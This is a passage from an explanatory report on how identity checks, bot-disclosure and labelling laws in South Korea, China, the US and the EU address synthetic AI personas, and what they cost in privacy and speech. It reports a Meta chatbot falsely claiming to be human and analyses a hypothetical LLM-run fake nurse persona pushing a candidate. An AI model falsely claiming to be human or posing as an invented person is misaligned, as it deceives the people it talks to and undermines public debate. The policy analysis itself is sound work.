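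Face checks also fail some groups more often than others. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. Many algorithms did worst on people of African or East Asian origin. Rates of failing to match two photos of the same person differed much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three.

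The error that matters depends on the check. Software that compares a selfie with a passport locks out a real person when it fails to match them to their photo, so the smaller gap applies. Software that allows one account per face locks out a newcomer when it wrongly matches them to someone already enrolled, so the larger gap applies. If such a system wrongly rejected one in 1,000 newcomers from one group, a tenfold difference in false matches would mean rejecting about one in 100 from another. The best algorithms have improved since 2019, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones a platform uses or how well they work on its users. Meta's explanation of its selfie check gives no error rates.

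Evidence about lockouts is mostly anecdotal. Like the Instagram user whose selfie videos failed, a commenter on Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) said they had lost access to an account, in this case with a car-rental company, after scoring too low on its CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. Other commenters pointed out that people who deleted their old Reddit posts one by one because they objected to the checks might look like bots and trigger a check.

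Anecdotes don't give a failure rate, but they show why the number of people a platform checks matters. Suppose again that 3% of real people fail verification. If the platform checked only the 198 real people the detector wrongly flagged in the earlier example, it would lock out about six. If it checked all 9,900, it would lock out 297.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea tried verifying the identity of nearly everyone who posted on its large websites. It had already required identity checks on election forums in 2005. The wider law followed a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

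From July 2007 the law covered web portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), a translation of the court's 2012 ruling, reports that the law covered 35 sites in 2007, 153 in 2009 and 146 in 2011. The regulator left out blogs, members-only sites and social networks because it regarded them as private spaces.

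Sites usually sent a user's name and resident registration number, the national identity number, to a credit-rating agency, which confirmed that they matched. The user could then post under a pseudonym. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, potentially forever if nobody deleted the post.

Cho and Kim used the law as a natural experiment in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. They collected posts from the politics board of a large portal, where people used pseudonyms, and from a newspaper forum that had always displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the previous year as a control.

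| Forum | Year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous | 2007 (law took effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Pseudonymous | 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 2007 (law took effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names | 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the pseudonymous forum fell by more than a quarter, whereas it had risen over the same dates a year earlier. Swearing on the real-name forum hardly changed in 2007, as one would expect if the law worked by reminding people that somebody could identify them.

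These findings have limits. Cho and Kim mention that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing members had to do nothing new. The law may therefore have changed what people believed about the consequences of posting more than it changed how traceable they were. A list of 34 words also misses insults that use other words. And the paper's analyses give different results for who improved. The totals show the clearest fall among people who posted most, but when the researchers followed individuals, people who had posted once swore less and the heaviest posters swore more.

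Other evidence is less favourable to the law. In the regulator's own study, malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and fell by only 0.9 percentage points the next year, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign. The government had announced the law's repeal by then, and only five of the sites still checked identities. On those five sites, 18.1% of comments contained abuse, compared with 11.5% on the others.

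Identity checks probably didn't make people ruder. The group of five sites is small, and people who wrote ten or more comments produced almost half of its comments, compared with a fifth elsewhere. Cho and Kwon still found more abuse on the checked sites after matching similar commenters, but matching people by how much they write doesn't account for differences in the readers each newspaper attracts.

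They also found that people who logged in through a social media account wrote abusive comments 10.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for others. They think this is because people behave better when readers can click through to their profile than when only the site and the police could identify them. If that is right, visible profiles may do more for civility than identity checks, but they do nothing against synthetic personas, because an operator can give a persona a convincing profile and keep it polite.

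### Did people stop posting in South Korea?

Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation. In the first three weeks after the law, daily posts on the pseudonymous forum fell from 462 to 388, while the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months both rose sharply, but the period overlapped with a presidential election, which would have drawn people to a politics forum anyway.

The totals may obscure a loss of occasional contributors. Of the people who posted on the pseudonymous forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the following month, down from 37% a year earlier. On the real-name forum, the share rose from 43% to 54%. People who had posted only once accounted for much of the drop on the pseudonymous forum. Each of them adds little to a count of posts, and they may have stopped for many reasons, including less interesting news.

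A count of posts also can't show what people left out. Somebody who keeps commenting on football but stops criticising the government looks just as active as before.

### The 2011 breach and the 2012 ruling

In July 2011 hackers allegedly stole the personal details of 35 million South Koreans, more than half the population, from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld and the portal Nate. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. The company might have held some of that data anyway, since large sites had collected identity numbers before the law required it. But the law gave sites a reason to keep collecting the data and required them to store it for users who posted.

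On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court struck the law down unanimously. The judges accepted that the government could legitimately try to reduce abuse, but they found that the law restricted anonymous speech and control over personal data more than it needed to. Several of their reasons apply to any identity requirement:

- The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts.
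- People could move to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post at all.
- Stored identity data could leak, or the police could use it for other purposes.
- People unsure of what the law prohibited would probably choose to stay silent.

Users had already found an easy way around the law on YouTube. Global Voices reports that in 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments for South Korean users instead of checking their identities. Users only had to change their country setting to post again. The regulator eventually decided that the law didn't apply to YouTube.

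The court also considered content policing a less restrictive alternative. Sites could remove or block illegal posts, victims could sue, and the police could trace offenders through internet addresses. The judges noted that using somebody else's name and registration number would defeat the identity check too.

That comparison suits defamation better than synthetic personas, whose lawful opinions contain nothing for a moderator to remove. A court reviewing an identity check aimed at covert manipulation might therefore be less confident that content policing could replace it. The court would still want evidence that the check worked, and the Korean law provides almost none, because researchers measured rudeness and participation but didn't count fake accounts.

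The court has since distinguished among identity rules. In 2021 it struck down a separate identity rule for news sites during election campaigns. In 2022 it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on public institutions' message boards, Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### China's internet ID

China also requires platforms to verify users' identities and has kept expanding the system. Until recently, each platform collected the identity data itself. On July 15, 2025, the government introduced a national internet ID that moves the check to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.

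To enrol, a person scans an identity document with a phone that can read its chip, then submits a face scan, a phone number and a password, according to Nationality For All's *China* (2026). They receive a number and a digital certificate, which they can use to log in to other services. Lemos (2025) explains in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* that the rules bar platforms from asking these users for identity details in plain form unless a law requires it or the users agree.

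This does reduce the personal data companies hold. An academic claimed, in an article reportedly published by the ministry, that the first 67 sites and apps to use the service collected 89% less personal information. A breach like the one at SK Communications would expose less if platforms did not hold users' names. But the ministry's service now holds the names and handles the log-ins, so the state no longer has to ask each platform who a user is.

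| System | Does the site learn the legal name? | Who could link one person's accounts on different sites? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2007–2012 | Usually | Police, by asking each site |
| China, platform checks | Yes | Police, by asking each site |
| China, internet ID | Usually not | The ministry, through its own service |
| Personhood credential | No | Nobody, if it works as designed |

Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 (2025) warned while the measure was still a draft that it would restrict expression and hinder human rights defenders' work. Shane Yi, a researcher at Chinese Human Rights Defenders, told Lemos that a person banned from one platform could previously still use others, whereas having the state certificate revoked could "effectively erase your entire online existence".

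Enrolment is voluntary and has grown quickly. Six million people had an internet ID in May 2025, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). By July 2026 the total was 40 million, according to the anniversary report from China's Ministry of Public Security, *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026). That is less than 4% of China's internet users, and they had used the service an average of seven times each, or 280 million times in total. But 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention the scheme, and some encourage organisations to prefer it, so it could become hard to avoid if enough of them do.

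According to the ministry's report, WeChat and several other services use the internet ID to tackle accounts that are "real name, not real person", meaning that the registered identity is genuine but somebody else is using the account. Real-name registration had evidently left enough of these accounts to make a second check worthwhile. Sellers of verified accounts exploit the same weakness elsewhere, and China has not eliminated it even though it can punish them severely.

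In November 2026 the government went further with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), which sets rules for a "distributed digital identity" that takes effect on March 1, 2027. It covers companies, industrial equipment and goods as well as people. The ministry will check individuals through the internet ID or other channels, and a blockchain, a shared record that is extremely hard to alter, will then issue their new identity.

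The rules describe the identity as managed by users themselves. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) objects that an operator authorised by the internet regulator will run the blockchain, that the identifiers are permanent, and that the rules encourage links to tax, transport and digital currency. A blockchain spreads copies of a record across many computers, but that doesn't limit the state's power if the state decides who may run them. Using the new identity is again voluntary.

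### What disclosure does to speech

Self-censorship is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no trace, and in China censors also delete some of the posts that people do write. Yang and Xu (2025) avoided both problems in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, which studies what happened when Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began showing users' locations on April 28, 2022. The label gave a province for people in China and a country for everyone else. Officials had justified such labels as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference.

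Yang and Xu had been checking comments on 165 government and media accounts every five minutes, so they captured many before censors could remove them. A glitch on Weibo also let them work out users' locations before the labels appeared. They then compared activity just before and after the change.

Overseas users, the intended target, did not withdraw. Their comments on international posts briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post, then returned to normal. The effect was instead on people in China who discussed another province's affairs. Comments on posts about local issues dropped from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, mostly because people from other provinces stopped writing, and the share of critical comments also fell. Replies insulting people for where they came from increased sharply.

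Yang and Xu conclude that people feared abuse from other users more than punishment by the state. People who feared the state would have been most careful about their own province, where officials could reach them. The evidence for this is less clear than their argument suggests. Comments from outsiders fell by 93%, and comments from locals initially fell by 92%, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post. The conclusion depends on locals soon returning while outsiders did not. The data also covers only the first days after an unannounced change, on accounts where people may be unusually careful.

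This result is discouraging for efforts to catch synthetic personas. The labels silenced real people by exposing their province, while a foreign operator who connected through a Chinese server would have appeared local. X's country labels reveal less than Weibo's did because they don't distinguish between regions of the same country, but they could still invite hostility towards people who comment on a country they have left.

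Evidence on Weibo's identity checks themselves is weaker. *Understanding Patterns of Users Who Repost Censored Posts on Weibo* (2021) found that certified users shared fewer posts that censors later removed. It cites earlier work suggesting that real-name registration may have stopped some certified users from writing about politics. But certified users also tend to be prominent and have more to lose, so they might have been careful even without the rule.

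### Age checks since 2025

Democracies have recently extended identity checks for a different reason, to protect children. Since July 2025 Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography and some other harmful material to keep children away from it with effective age checks, such as photo ID or an age estimate from a selfie. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Many other states have similar laws. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s followed in December, and it bars platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age.

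These laws have made identity checks familiar on sites that would otherwise avoid them. Reddit, for example, may have to use government ID in Britain, Australia and some US states. An adult wrongly judged to be underage may have to hand over a document to overturn the decision, and Discord's leak shows that such documents can be exposed.

There is no good evidence that age checks reduce the number of fake accounts, and there are several reasons to expect little effect. An age check tests only whether the user is old enough, so a 35-year-old operator can legitimately pass it for a thousand personas unless the platform compares faces or documents across accounts. In Britain, a persona used to argue about local politics may never open the restricted material that triggers the check. An operator can also connect from a country without such a law.

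Australia's law could do more because it applies to holding an account at all. But platforms can often infer that a user is an adult from the account's age or past behaviour, and a persona that claims to be a 40-year-old nurse will usually look like one. The Australian figures described earlier measure how many children stayed on social media, not how many accounts were fake.

An age check might still stop some careless operators, because a selfie requirement adds work for each account. A regulator could test this by asking platforms for their estimated share of fake accounts before and after the checks began, in countries with and without such a law.

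### The privacy cost of policing content

With content policing, a platform does not need to store passports, but it has to read what everybody writes. This is a modest intrusion for public posts, which anyone can read, and a much greater one for private messages. Romance and investment frauds that use synthetic personas take place mostly in private conversations, so a platform that relied on content to catch them would have to scan everyone's messages. End-to-end encryption prevents this by letting only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the platform has to rely on victims' reports or on what it knows about the accounts.

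Analysing text can also reveal who somebody is. The Zurich researchers' language model profiled users of r/changemyview from their old posts, and a platform could do the same to all its users without asking for an identity document. The behavioural records it keeps to find coordinated accounts would add to these profiles. A pseudonymous writer may not be much safer with a platform that holds these records than with one that holds their name, particularly if the police can request them.

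The other harm is wrongful removal, which accounts for about one in eleven of the items Meta takes down from Facebook. An identity check can at least give a real person a way to prove who they are. Someone whose post a classifier misjudged has to persuade the platform to read it differently, which is harder if the appeal goes to another AI system. But a wrongful removal is easier to undo than a leak, because a platform can restore a post or an account and nobody can retrieve a leaked passport photo.

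Content policing can also lead people to keep quiet. Yang and Xu cite research finding that Chinese censors removed up to 90% of sensitive posts within 24 hours. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 526 Weibo users and found that those who felt a greater need to censor themselves reported a greater effect on their mood and their desire to speak. Users who reported a greater effect also tended to support censorship more, perhaps because people come to accept rules they have to live with, though a single survey can't establish which came first.

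Moderation doesn't have to be so harsh. In 2020 the South Korean company Kakao tightened its penalties for abusive comments on news articles and let users hide comment sections. Comments containing abusive language then fell by more than 20%, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao "Increase in Malicious Comment Reports After Strengthening News Comment Sanctions"*. That is close to the best result found for the real-name law, though the figure comes from Kakao itself and there was no control group.

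Anonymous speakers are in the most danger where a government can use both methods, because it can find a post by scanning and then look up the writer's name in the identity record. If a platform scans posts but holds no names, a dissident may lose the post or the account. The dissident can go to prison if the platform or the state also knows who wrote it.

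## What do bot-disclosure and labelling laws require, and can they be enforced?

Bot-disclosure and labelling laws require much less than an identity check. Operators must disclose that an account is automated, or that a machine made a picture or text, but they usually don't have to give their names. A dissident who writes every post by hand has nothing to disclose. But the operator of a synthetic persona can break such a law by saying nothing, and enforcement then depends on someone noticing the violation and proving it.

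### California's 2019 bot law

California's SB 1001 took effect on July 1, 2019, and was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot to communicate with somebody in California online if the person using it:

- intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity,
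- does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
- wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Operators who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable.

These conditions leave loopholes. The law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains. An operator who glances at each AI-written post and clicks "publish" could argue that a person posted it. A network that spends a year making people angry about immigration without naming a candidate could argue that it wasn't trying to influence a vote. The law also puts no duty on online platforms, so they can leave up bots they know are undisclosed.

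The section sets no fine of its own, so prosecutors would have to use California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

In 2025 Assembly member Lori Wilson tried to fix most of this with AB 410, which would have dropped the conditions about intent, sales and votes and repealed the platform exemption. A bot would have had to identify itself in its first message to a person and answer truthfully if asked whether it was human. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. If a court counted each person misled as one violation, a persona that had replied to 500 Californians could have cost its operator $500,000.

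The duty to answer truthfully would have closed a gap in the 2019 law. The committee's analysis cites a WIRED test of "Max", a chatbot character on Meta's apps. A label under the character's name identified it as AI, but when WIRED asked, it replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" Under the 2019 law, the label might be enough to protect Meta.

AB 410 passed the Assembly 77 to 2, Microsoft supported it, and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations knew of no opponents. The committee warned in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) that the new penalty might bring more cases to the state's courts. It shelved the bill on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), so the narrower law still applies.

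### Laws for companies that run chatbots

Since 2024, states have mostly regulated chatbots that a company offers openly, where users may still not realise that they are talking to software.

| Law | Who must act | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must disclose at the start of high-risk conversations | Up to $2,500 per violation |
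| Maine (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots in trade | When a reasonable consumer could think the chatbot is human | Those in the state's unfair trade practices law |
| New York (2025) | Operators of AI companions | At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person could think the chatbot is human | Users can sue for at least $1,000 |
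| California AB 1609 (2026) | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | When a reasonable person could think a customer service chatbot is human | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |

The two California laws don't overlap much. SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025), while AB 1609 applies only to those. AB 1609, enacted on September 28, bans large businesses from claiming that such a chatbot is human. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

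SB 243 is the easiest of these laws for an ordinary person to use, because users can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. They can also recover their lawyers' fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The law would help someone misled by a company's companion app, but it fits a romance scammer's persona on a dating site much less well, because the scammer offers no chatbot platform and the victim doesn't know whom to sue.

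A New York law passed in December 2025 comes closest to regulating synthetic personas directly. It requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people who look real but don't resemble any identifiable performer. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law covers only advertisements, so it doesn't require a label on an invented person who recommends a senator in a comment thread.

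### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses such a system for anything other than a purely personal, non-professional activity. Three of the duties in Article 50 could apply to a synthetic persona:

- **Bot disclosure.** Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts.
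- **Marking.** Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read.
- **Labelling.** Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how regulators will probably read the law. They list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This second disclosure would hurt a covert campaign more than an AI label, because readers would learn, for example, that forty supposed residents all speak for one client.

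Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026). It postponed high-risk rules but changed little in Article 50. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market got until December 2 to start marking their output. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and the duty to disclose bots was not postponed.

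In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Companies that sign it can use its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate. By November 18, 266 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026). TikTok and xAI, which makes Grok, are not on the list. The code doesn't cover the bot-disclosure duty, so signing it doesn't commit a company to anything on bots that pose as people.

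### China's labelling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. They require companies that offer AI services to put a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files and, in many cases, to add a label that users can see or hear. The rules cover text, images, audio and video.

Platforms have to check what people upload, and the label they add depends on what they find:

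1. If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
2. If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content.

Users must declare AI content and label it with the platform's tool. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. A user can ask an AI service for output without a visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep records of the request for at least six months. Investigators could later use those records to find out who asked for the unlabelled output. The measures leave penalties, including fines, to other laws.

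### One persona under three laws

Suppose a political consultancy outside the US and the EU uses an LLM to run an account under the name "Ruth Calder", a fictional retired nurse from Fresno. The account praises a candidate for California state treasurer several times a day, answers anyone who replies, and never mentions AI. All the praise is opinion.

SB 1001 probably covers Ruth, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove it. The consultancy clearly wants to influence a vote, and its silence about AI is some evidence that it intends to mislead. It is harder to establish that it deceives people about the content of the communication. If Ruth writes that after 30 years on hospital wards she trusts this candidate with the health budget, a prosecutor could argue that the invented career is part of the content. The consultancy would reply that the content is a sincere opinion about a candidate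 and only the speaker is false. The prosecutor would also need the platform's records to show that software ran the account, and perhaps the consultancy's internal messages to show its intent. A court can order an American platform to hand over records, but a foreign firm can ignore such an order.

If Ruth posed as a retired nurse in Lyon and praised a French candidate instead, the EU rules would fit her much better. The consultancy built the system and put it into use under its own authority, so it would probably count as the provider and would have to make Ruth disclose that she is AI. It would also be the deployer, and the Commission's guidelines count political opinions as text on matters of public interest. The rules would apply wherever the consultancy is based, because it would have aimed the posts at people in the EU. A regulator would have to prove that a machine wrote the posts,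 but not that anyone meant to deceive or that a statement was false.

If an employee of the consultancy properly reviewed each reply and sent it by hand, the duty to disclose bots would no longer apply, because readers would be dealing with the employee. The consultancy could then claim the labelling exception for text that a person has reviewed. But that exception also requires a person or organisation to take editorial responsibility, and under the guidelines their identity and contact details should be easy to find. Using the exception properly would reveal who was behind Ruth. An amateur who ran her at home out of enthusiasm for the candidate would have a better defence, because the deployer duties exclude purely personal activity.

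The consultancy would break the rules if it posted AI text on a Chinese platform such as Weibo without declaring it, wherever the consultancy was based. The authorities could order Weibo to deal with the account without having to find the consultancy. But if the consultancy pasted in plain text from a foreign model, Weibo would find no metadata and would have to rely on "other traces" of AI, which the detectors described earlier often miss in short posts.

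In all three places, the platform has the best evidence, but only China requires it to look for AI-written text. The AI Act doesn't treat a platform that only carries other people's posts as a deployer, and the guidelines only encourage it to preserve labels. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions labels on realistic fake images, audio and video as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, but those labels wouldn't help with Ruth's comments.

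### Enforcement so far

China has publicly reported by far the most enforcement. In February 2026, regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that this was the first major action regulators had disclosed under the labelling rules.

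In April, China's cyberspace regulator found that three services owned by ByteDance, including the video editor Jianying, had not labelled AI content effectively. It ordered them to fix this and penalised those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

By September a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals also include vulgar content, false information and material that harms children. The published examples mostly involve people who did something worse than omit a label, such as swapping in a public figure's face or voice. They don't show how often polite personas with lawful opinions are caught.

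California's bot law was in its seventh year when the Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 analysis that it needed strengthening, but the committee cited no case under it. It would have had good reason to mention any case that a prosecutor had won or lost. The omission doesn't prove that nobody has sued, but it suggests that the law has had little effect in court.

American authorities have instead used older laws against deception. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general settled with Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and likes. Since October 2024 an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including those attributed to people who don't exist. The rule applies whether or not a machine wrote the review.

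Article 50 has been enforceable in Europe for only four months, and the last marking deadline passed three days ago. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, so journalists who uncover an undisclosed persona could start a case. Fining an operator abroad would still be difficult. In 2018 US prosecutors indicted 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's fake American accounts, and none has stood trial in the United States.

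### Do these laws bind only honest operators?

Sceptics argue that a rule against lying about AI will not stop an operator who already lies about a name, a career and a home town. The burden then falls on those who use AI openly, such as the coffee bar whose bot takes orders on X. The developers who disclosed the AI fact-checker on YouTube may even have lost comments by disclosing it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments and finds that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who didn't.

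The argument is persuasive for Ruth's consultancy, but many operators are neither honest nor beyond the law's reach. The marketing agencies that plant praise on Reddit have customers, offices and bank accounts, so a fine could make them stop. They would also find it harder to recruit staff or clients for work that was plainly illegal.

A disclosure rule can also make a violation easier to prove, as X's own rule on automated accounts does. Under a rule like AB 410's, a prosecutor would need to show only that an AI system ran Ruth's account without disclosing that fact. Such a law adds little to what a willing platform can do, but it lets prosecutors seek penalties and demand evidence from an unwilling platform.

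This advantage shrinks as people use more AI, because a court would have to decide how much human involvement keeps an account from counting as a bot. AB 410 would have covered accounts where generative AI produces "substantially all" of the posts. That would include Ruth, but it might also include a shy person who approves each message but has a chatbot write them all, unless a court decided that such an account didn't communicate "autonomously".

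Legislators could also put the duty on companies that operators depend on. An AI company could train its models to say they are AI when somebody sincerely asks, and could mark all their output. The EU does part of this by requiring providers to design interactive systems that disclose their nature when people ask. But Article 50 applies to finished systems and doesn't explicitly cover the general-purpose models they are built on. If the consultancy builds Ruth on a rented model, it becomes the provider of the resulting system, so the duty to disclose falls on the party that wants to deceive. The Commission only encourages the model's developer to help.

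Even a duty on model developers would not constrain operators who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The groups in China, Iran and Israel that reportedly ran thousands of autonomous bots in 2026 used open-source AI. An operator could remove a built-in disclosure with some further training, or have another model rewrite the marked text.

Duties on platforms would reach more operators, because even a persona that uses a modified model needs an account somewhere. China's approach shows that a government can make platforms check for labels, but it also shows the danger of mislabelling. A platform that faces penalties for missing AI text has a reason to label anything doubtful, so it will mark many real people's posts as suspected AI.

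### What labels do to readers

Labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive, though supporters of disclosure often assume it does. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that, even though more than nine in ten participants believed them. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

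The result applies to arguments, which readers can judge on their merits whoever makes them. Ruth's posts rely on who she claims to be. "I was a nurse for 30 years, and I trust her" gives readers almost no reason to agree once they know that Ruth was never a nurse. A label should therefore reduce the persuasiveness of a persona that relies on claimed experience more than that of one that argues well, although this experiment didn't test that. It also used single messages, so it doesn't show how readers react when they learn that half the supporters in a thread are automated.

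Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. If a platform mistakenly labelled a real person's post as suspected AI, readers would probably trust the post less.

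Posts without labels may gain unearned credibility. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when they attached fact-check warnings to some false headlines, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable, apparently because they assumed that somebody had checked them. The warnings concerned falsehood rather than AI, so AI labels could have a different effect.

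When some bots label themselves, readers can reasonably trust unlabelled accounts somewhat more. Suppose that 20 of 100 accounts are bots and 15 of them label themselves. Only 5 of the other 85 accounts are bots, so the chance that an unlabelled account is a bot falls from 20% to about 6%. But the operators of those 5 bots chose to hide them, and readers who assume that every unlabelled account is human are easier to fool than before.

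### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people say things, so a government must justify requiring a label. Courts are most lenient with advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. States can generally require businesses to give factual, uncontroversial information about their own services when this prevents deception. A notice that a customer service agent is software fits that rule well.

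This leniency has limits. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled that California probably could not require pregnancy centres to post notices that included information about state-funded abortions, partly because the notices described services the centres didn't offer.

Political speech gets much stronger protection. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down the law behind the fine, treating an author's decision to remain anonymous as part of the freedom of speech. It had already struck down a Los Angeles rule requiring names and addresses on handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960). A state defending a bot-labelling law can reply that a label reveals no name and that McIntyre was a single real person. The Court has also accepted some political disclosure rules.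 In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld a requirement that political advertisements identify who paid for them.

The required size of a label also matters. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The law allowed labelled parody, but the label had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in one satirist's video.

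Courts have separately limited what states can require platforms to disclose. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites to publish details of the political advertisements they carried. A federal appeals court found in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) that the state could not apply this law to news sites. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court found that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A state that required platforms to find and label AI-written political comments would probably face a similar challenge.

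A bot-disclosure law can threaten anonymity even if it doesn't require anyone to give their name. An early version of SB 1001 would have made platforms respond when users reported suspected bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people falsely reported as bots might have to reveal their identities to prove they were human, and legislators removed the requirement. The 2025 Supreme Court ruling on Texas's age checks doesn't settle the anonymity question, because it concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, not political opinions.

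Ruth's operator would get little help from these cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Her American readers do have those rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. A requirement to label foreign bots is therefore easier to defend than a rule that stops Americans from reading their posts.

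### Proposals

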